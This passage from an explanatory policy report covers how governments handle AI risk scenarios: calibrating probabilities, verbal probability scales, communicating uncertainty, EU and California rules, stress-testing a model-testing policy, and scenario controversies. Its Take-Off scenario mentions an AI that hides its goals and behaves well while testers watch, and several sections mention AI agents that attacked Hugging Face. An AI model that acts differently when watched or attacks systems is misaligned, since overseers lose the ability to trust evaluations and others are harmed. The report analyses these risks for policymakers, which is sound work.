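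So the difference between 60 and 70 per cent carried information, but the case for decimals is much weaker. On the average question, forecasts needed only about six bands to avoid a detectable loss of accuracy from rounding. The average superforecaster could use about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. The test was deliberately cautious, so the real limit may be finer, but nobody showed that they could tell 3.7 per cent from 3.8.

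The results were mixed for small probabilities, which matter most for AI catastrophes. Rounding every forecast in the lowest of the seven equal bands (0 to 14 per cent) to about 7 per cent made the superforecasters' scores 86 per cent worse on average. For all forecasters together, the average score got 3 per cent worse, but the score on the median question improved slightly. Under a scoring rule that penalises misplaced certainty more heavily, rounding improved both. A minister therefore has good reason to care whether forecasters with excellent records say 1 or 5 per cent, but less reason to care about that difference in other people's forecasts.

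The forecasters also looked only 76 days ahead on average, so the study can't show that a probability for 2030 deserves the same detail.

### How officials respond to percentages

A percentage might still do harm by making guesswork look like science. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided percentages because numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and 3,017 members of the public.

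In the first experiment, people read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight an insurgency. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and others read that the chance was 65 per cent. If percentages create an illusion of rigour, they should make people keener to act and less willing to wait for more information.

Percentages instead lowered the public's support for acting by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostages, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But in a second group of 208 officials, who read all three stories, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. More caution isn't always better, and the researchers don't know what caused it. Perhaps "very likely" just sounds more encouraging than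 "80 per cent".

The second experiment gave the sceptics some support. Participants judged 35 questions, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. They answered with either a percentage or one of seven terms. Percentages made the error scores 14 per cent worse among officials and 11 per cent worse among the public, because people who used them gave more extreme answers. The officials' estimates were on average 26 points away from 50 per cent when they used numbers, and 19 points away when they used words. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the increase in error. In the better half of each sample, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

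Experience may explain why this seems to contradict the tournament result, in which coarser answers did worse. The tournament forecasters had practice, and many had training, while the officials in the experiment answered without preparation. A short menu of words may protect overconfident beginners but hold back skilled forecasters. Training could make the menu unnecessary, since Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of it significantly improved officials' judgements. For AI risk, the two experiments suggest that the expert who supplies a percentage is a greater concern than the minister who reads it.

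### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 per cent, which jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

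He proposed five terms with fixed meanings:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent first tried 11 terms but decided the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. The shorter scale is still awkward for risks. It has no term for 15 per cent, and Kent noticed that "unlikely" makes a 30 per cent chance of something important sound too small. He reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

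Many colleagues ignored or laughed at the scheme, and the misunderstandings continued. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took that to mean the odds were good.

The IPCC later adopted its own scale, on which "very likely" means more than 90 per cent and "unlikely" means less than 33. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested it on people in 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Budescu (2016) summarises almost 11,000 responses in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people's estimates were much closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Readers will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of a disaster that experts call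 "very unlikely" and underestimate the chance of one they call "very likely".

Professionals also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, perhaps because even a 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche is alarmingly high. AI analysts who are used to tiny probabilities could easily interpret the word the same way.

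Defining the terms in a glossary hardly helps. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and compared the probability range each person had in mind with the official one. The ranges overlapped by 32 per cent on average when people saw only the words, and by 66 per cent when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that popped up under the mouse, helped much less than the brackets. In an earlier study by Budescu's team, readers clicked on such a link only one time in eight. If the ministry writes "very unlikely", it should add "(1 to 10 per cent)" every time.

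### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials may fear that a range will make them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and others also saw a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

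Across the four experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The vague statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21. In the team's later trial with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

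Unlike unemployment figures, scenarios describe the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) includes a study that tested a projection on 2,309 people in Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range made no significant difference to trust. Neither set of studies tested a range as wide as those given for some AI risks, which can run from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

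Some loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable. It is more worrying that readers' sense of the uncertainty didn't change significantly when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range. A minister may read "1 to 10 per cent" without noticing that the top is ten times the bottom, so the brief should include that comparison.

### Writing the brief

SaferAI warns against basing decisions on its exact figures, and the same warning applies to most AI risk estimates. A ministry still has to record some estimate, and it could start by showing where each number comes from.

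| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 3 | the ministry's incident log, which misses attacks that nobody noticed |
| Chance of getting in | 3.5% (1 to 10%) | guesses by ten experts, October 2026 |
| Chance that backups fail | 35% | a test in which 14 of 40 hospitals failed |
| Yearly chance of a long outage | about 4% (1 to 10%) | the three lines above, multiplied |

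The sources belong in the table because warnings elsewhere tend to get lost. Kent's office once had to produce tables of near-guesswork about a foreign weapons stockpile. In case the tables became separated from their caveats, the office printed across them in red that nobody should use them without the caveats. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that, before the invasion of Iraq, Britain's secret assessments included warnings about weak intelligence, but the government's 2002 public dossier left them out or made them unclear.

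If an input is a guess, the result should be given only to an order of magnitude. In the hospital estimate, the tenfold range for break-ins gives the answer a tenfold range too, and counting the attempts more carefully wouldn't narrow it. If the number of attempts were also a guess, anywhere from one to ten a year, the answer could be anything from 0.35 to 35 per cent. It may then be more honest to write only Kent's "possible" than to give a number, provided the brief also explains what to prepare for.

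The analysts should round only at the end. If they round their inputs first, to 3, 4 per cent and 40 per cent, they get 4.8 per cent, which is almost enough to justify the safeguard, instead of 3.7 per cent.

A scenario should report disagreement between experts separately from any combined estimate. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, some US intelligence officers put the chance that he was in the compound at 30 or 40 per cent, and others at 80 or 90. Barack Obama listened to them all and concluded that it was "basically 50–50". Combining the views was reasonable, since he had to decide, and the team that won the forecasting tournament did so by pooling many people's forecasts. But an average doesn't show why people disagree, and the ministry may be able to check the reason.

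Suppose five of the ministry's ten experts put the chance of a break-in at 1 per cent and the other five put it at 6 per cent. The table gives the average, 3.5 per cent, which none of them believes. If the lower figure is right, the yearly chance of a long outage is about 1 per cent and the minister should refuse the safeguard. If the higher figure is right, the chance of a long outage is about 6 per cent and she should buy it. If the first group assumed that hospital staff need a second code to log in from home and the second group assumed that they don't, the ministry can ring the hospitals to find out which is true.

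## How do governments use scenarios, and what goes wrong?

Scenarios reach governments in several ways. Civil servants test plans against them, experts describe them to legislators, and laws in Europe and California now require AI companies to assess the catastrophes their models could cause. There is plenty of evidence that governments use scenarios, but much less that scenarios improve their decisions.

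### Inside the UK's health department

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to departments that use its 2030 scenarios. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. In a stress test, they check how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third, they add a shock, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work.

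The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own use. It wanted to know how the health system would use, govern and benefit from very capable AI, so it assumed AI would be that capable and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each scenario further into the future. Officials then compared the effects on patients, staff and equity, and asked clinicians, regulators and others whether the scenarios were credible.

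That choice left out Open Frontier, the scenario with weeks-long hacking campaigns. It may be the most important of the five for a minister worried about hospital security. The omission may have made sense because the department was studying its wider AI strategy, but anyone who reuses its three scenarios for a security plan will also leave out Open Frontier. The published account describes the method but doesn't identify any decision that changed because of it.

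The OECD says that its four scenarios, by Hobbs and colleagues, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which independent experts summarise the evidence on AI risks for governments. The report gives the scenarios a large audience, but it doesn't recommend particular policies, so it is hard to trace any decision back to them.

### Five minutes in the Senate

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave US senators a forecast, a scenario and two recommendations in one short talk. He estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. In his scenario, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and would rely on the AI to explain what was happening. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as an early sign, and warned that automated research would involve groups of agents hundreds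 of times larger.

He first recommended much more transparency, saying that METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of several incidents. He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for it, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share.

The two recommendations depend on the forecast to different degrees. Better access for investigators is cheap and would be useful even if automated research were 20 years away, because agents have already attacked a company. Cutting research computing by four-fifths would be very expensive. A senator who puts the chance of automation by 2028 at 5 per cent could reasonably support the first and reject the second.

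### What the law asks for in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can follow a voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code includes these commitments:

| Measure | What a company that signs agrees to do |
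|---|---|
| 1.1 | Estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached |
| 2.2 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies |
| 3.3 | Model the risk with state-of-the-art methods, building on those scenarios |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm |
| 4.1 | Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |

The company agrees not to go ahead until the risk is acceptable. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

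The code leaves many decisions to the companies. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", and an estimate can be a single word such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "state of the art" and that experts don't agree on what it is. Jan and Charbel argue in *A call for better risk modelling* that even the best current methods have severe flaws.

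Practice also varies between companies. In its comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Anthropic maps possible attackers, methods and harms to judge whether a model is close to a dangerous threshold. The institute found no public safety framework for at least three other companies.

The risk tiers matter most to our health minister. Companies have to define them by what a model can do, though they may add other measures. A template from METR includes sample wording for an unacceptable tier, in which a model could carry out cyberattacks as sophisticated as a nation state's for no more than human experts would cost. A model well below that level could still help a gang shut down a regional hospital network.

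### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to either of these outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
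- more than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at 100 people.

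The hospital scenario would probably fall outside this definition. The invented estimate for a long outage was £50 million to £200 million, far below $1 billion, and much of that would be lost working time rather than property damage. More than 50 patients might die or suffer serious injury, but a court could find meaningful human oversight if gang members were directing the agents. The same attack might count if the gang had left the agents to run unsupervised.

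Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a model. They also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. The law doesn't require scenarios or probabilities.

Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in New York and Illinois. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy worldwide. The law, SB 53, may also get stricter. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging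 Face.

### An illustration: one policy in five futures

Suppose the UK required AI developers with more than £500 million in yearly revenue to submit every new model to government testers before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and could delay the release until the company added safeguards. The following stress test uses the UK's five scenarios, but the policy and the verdicts are invented for illustration.

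| Scenario | Where the policy holds | Where it fails | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Large firms survive a market crash, and slow progress gives testers time | Agents still surprise their users after release | Test again after release |
| Open Frontier | Testers see the big firms' models | Many dangerous models come from other firms or from China, and users strip out safeguards | Choose models by ability, not by the developer's revenue |
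| Augmented Growth | Allies share safety standards | Nobody can confirm that every country complies | Accept allies' test results and spend the time saved on checking the rest |
| Transformation Economy | Two US firms make the leading models, so there are few to test | The UK depends on those firms and can't easily refuse them; tests don't measure job losses | Test jointly with the US, and deal with jobs separately |
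| Take-Off | Testers see models before the British public does | The US has used the models for months, and the AI hides its goals | Seek access before internal use, and don't treat a pass as proof of safety |

The policy does worst in Open Frontier and Take-Off, for different reasons. In Open Frontier the testers don't see enough of the models, so better tests wouldn't help much. Suppose the testers recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous models they examine. If large firms make nine in ten of the dangerous models, as they might in Slow Burn, the testers catch 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8). If large firms make only three in ten, the testers catch 24 per cent, and even a perfect test would catch only 30 per cent. Choosing which models to test by their ability might let the testers examine seven in ten of the dangerous models, and the existing test would then catch 56 per cent.

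Governments can't always stop the use of a model that tests show is dangerous. The UK can't recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, so a test result for such a model is mainly a warning to hospitals. California's legislators acknowledged a similar gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

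In Take-Off, the tests themselves are unreliable because an AI system that hides its goals could behave well while the testers are watching. More tests of the same kind would not help, since the system would pass those too.

The Government Office for Science advises departments to look for actions that recur across scenarios, and to separate what they can do now from what depends on persuading others. Testing models again after release would help in at least four of the five scenarios, and the UK could do it without anyone's permission once a model is on sale. Access to models before companies use them internally would need American cooperation, so the UK should seek it through negotiation rather than legislation.

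One of the office's suggested shocks applies directly to this policy. Governments expect agreed safety checks to work, but the checks might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every possible use. The minister should therefore ask what would happen to her hospitals if a model that passed turned out to be dangerous. Working backups and a second emergency contractor would help the hospitals cope, which no amendment to the testing law would do.

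Another analyst could fill in the table differently, for example by giving the UK more influence over American firms. This sort of exercise is more useful for finding weaknesses in a policy than for proving that it is sound.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Governments can also use tabletop exercises, which the *AI 2027* team used to write its story, to rehearse a crisis. RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the 1990s to study nuclear proliferation and later used them for cyberattacks. Participants deal with a crisis set some years ahead, then with its aftermath, and then return to the present to decide what the government should do now. RAND has since adapted the format to advanced AI.

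*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of AI development. In 2024 its organisers described what facilitators had seen in 43 games. Races between teams were destabilising, teams often reached international agreements but these proved fragile, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Those observations could help a minister think about what to prepare for, but they are weak evidence about the real world because the designers wrote the rules and many of the players already cared about AI risk.

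Exercises like these are good at revealing clashes between plans that look fine separately, such as three hospital regions' reliance on one emergency contractor.

Some experimental evidence suggests that role-play helps people predict what others will do. In 2002, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green published a study of six conflicts. People who acted out the conflicts predicted the real decisions correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for people who read the descriptions and guessed. That is a large advantage, but Green did not test whether role-play leads to better policy.

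Governments can also identify the right problems in an exercise and then do little about them. In 2016 the UK rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans were inadequate. It had still not acted on many of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived.

### Two billion combinations of policies

AI can now write the scenarios and judge the policies too. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* on three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, they used three short stories written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone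 can be combined in just over two billion ways (2³¹).

A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of remedies were in force. Another step uses a model that the researchers matched to the public's ratings, to score how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, each from 1 to 5. The value of a set of remedies is:

F = αM − βC + γD

*M* is the improvement in the story, *C* is the cost and *D* is how much the public wants the remedies. A policymaker chooses the weights α, β and γ. To calculate *M*, the team weighted severity at 0.65 and the number of people affected at 0.35. If the severity score falls from 4 to 3 and the score for people affected falls from 3 to 2.5, the improvement is 0.825. The computer can't try all two billion combinations, so it keeps the better ones it tries and varies them.

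With equal weights, the method picked only a few cheap and popular remedies, but it picked many more when reducing harm was given more weight. Comparing these results could help a ministry see which disagreements are about cost.

The method measures *perceived* harm reduction, as Barnett and colleagues make clear, so it can't show whether a remedy works. If the language model rewrites a story so that voters read the labels on AI-generated articles, labelling will look effective whether or not real voters read them. The researchers also rated the costs themselves, and they agreed only moderately. They say that such simulations should support decision-makers early in planning and never replace them, and that seems right. So far the method has produced candidates for further study, and nobody has compared its choices with the results of real policies.

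There is no strong evidence that any of these methods improves government decisions. A government could gather some by choosing at random which draft policies to stress-test, then counting over the following years how many failures officials had to fix in the tested and untested policies.

### 65,000 deaths

In July 2009, as swine flu spread, the UK government published a "reasonable worst case" to help hospitals and other services prepare. A reasonable worst case is a severe version of a risk that is still plausible enough to plan for. This one assumed that 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and that up to 0.35 per cent of those people would die. In a population of about 61 million, that is roughly 64,000 deaths, close to the official figure of 65,000.

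Newspapers put the 65,000 figure in their headlines, and many readers thought the government expected that many deaths. By October, officials had cut the worst case to 1,000. The pandemic killed 457 people in the UK.

A worst case is supposed to be worse than what usually happens, so the much lower death toll doesn't prove that the planning was wrong. But the public had no equally prominent figure for the most likely outcome. Dame Deirdre Hine, who led the official review in 2010, also found that ministers had expected more from early modelling than it could deliver. She advised teaching ministers and senior officials the strengths and limits of scientific advice, and repeating this at the start of an emergency. A parliamentary committee reviewing the episode in 2011 wanted the government to put more emphasis on the most probable outcome and the range around it.

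A worst case can also mislead planners. In 2024, the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government for preparing mainly for flu and relying on single worst-case scenarios. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. A health ministry that plans only for one large AI attack could likewise be unprepared for three small ones in the same week.

### The memo from June 2028

A privately published scenario can frighten people just as quickly. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, and Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace office workers, companies spend the savings on more AI, and laid-off workers stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. US unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index falls 38 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral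 AI doomsday essay*.

The essay appeared on a Sunday, and the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points the next day. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM fell 13 per cent and that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

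Accounts differ on how much of the market's fall the essay caused. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, blamed it for most of the selling, but noted that fears about AI had already hit several industries and that investors were nervous. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) interpreted the fall more as a sign of investors' stretched expectations than of an AI crisis. Many of the companies that the essay named fell sharply, which suggests that it had some effect. Estimating how much would require comparing them with similar companies that it didn't name.

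The authors had stated clearly that the essay was not a prediction, but people still reacted as though it were, as they had with the figure of 65,000 deaths.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. It pointed out that advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, whereas the essay described those jobs collapsing. It also argued that replacing office workers would need far more computing power, and that the price of computing would rise until some workers cost less than AI. It added that the profits from AI would not vanish, because their owners would spend or invest them.

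The job figures are a fair objection to the essay's starting point, but they can't show what will happen by 2028. The argument about profits is stronger because it challenges a step the scenario depends on, but some economists replied that output can grow for decades while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain during the early Industrial Revolution. A finance ministry could ignore the 38 per cent figure and still check how many large mortgages depend on jobs that AI might replace.

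Governments should take extra care when they publish scenarios, because investors and the public will assume that officials have non-public information. A health ministry that named its emergency contractor in a published scenario could damage the company and show criminals whom to attack.

### Who writes the scenario?

Almost everyone who writes AI scenarios has something to gain from them. Citrini sells research, and Citadel Securities trades shares. Kokotajlo's organisation is known for forecasting very rapid progress. A department that stress-tests its own policy has an interest in the policy passing. Under the European code, an AI company writes the scenarios used to help decide whether it can sell its product.

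The usual defence of relying on interested parties is that they are also the ones with the knowledge. This is largely true of AI companies, which know things about their models that no regulator does. A source's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its scenario more closely, but it doesn't make the scenario false. OpenAI may have asked for a tougher SB 53 out of conviction or because it expected tougher rules anyway, but its amendments have the same merits either way.

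The laws make some checking possible. The European Commission can see companies' unredacted frameworks, and the code asks companies to give outside evaluators access to their models. California forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. As a further check, a ministry could pay a critic of each policy to write one of the scenarios used to test it.

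### Harms that nobody has to model

SB 53 covers single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up slowly. If AI gradually made hospital records less reliable and thousands of patients got the wrong treatment over five years, there might be no single incident for the law to cover. Mass unemployment wouldn't count either. In earlier research that Barnett and colleagues drew on, members of the public placed unemployment among the five most severe of 50 possible harms from AI in the media.

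Defenders of narrow laws reply that a regulator can't enforce a duty to foresee everything, and that other laws already deal with patient safety and employment. Both points are reasonable. But narrow laws also mean that companies with large research staffs will keep producing scenarios about weapons and runaway agents. Nobody has a similar duty to write one about hospital records, so a health ministry will probably have to pay for that itself.

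### Scenarios past their date

Kokotajlo gave senators his 50 per cent figure on 30 September. Less than six weeks later, his team said that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The two forecasts use different definitions, but a senator who still quotes the first is probably describing slower progress than Kokotajlo now expects.

The laws allow much slower revision. Companies that sign the European code review their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident or a major change in a model. California also requires a yearly review. At their recent pace, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual reviews.

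Measure 7.2 of the European code offers a more practical approach than constant rewriting. A company that reports that a model's risks are acceptable must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. The health ministry could put a similar list on the first page of its hospital scenario. It might promise to rewrite the scenario if a gang attacks a hospital with unsupervised agents, more than a third of hospitals fail a backup test, or a fourth region signs up with the same contractor.
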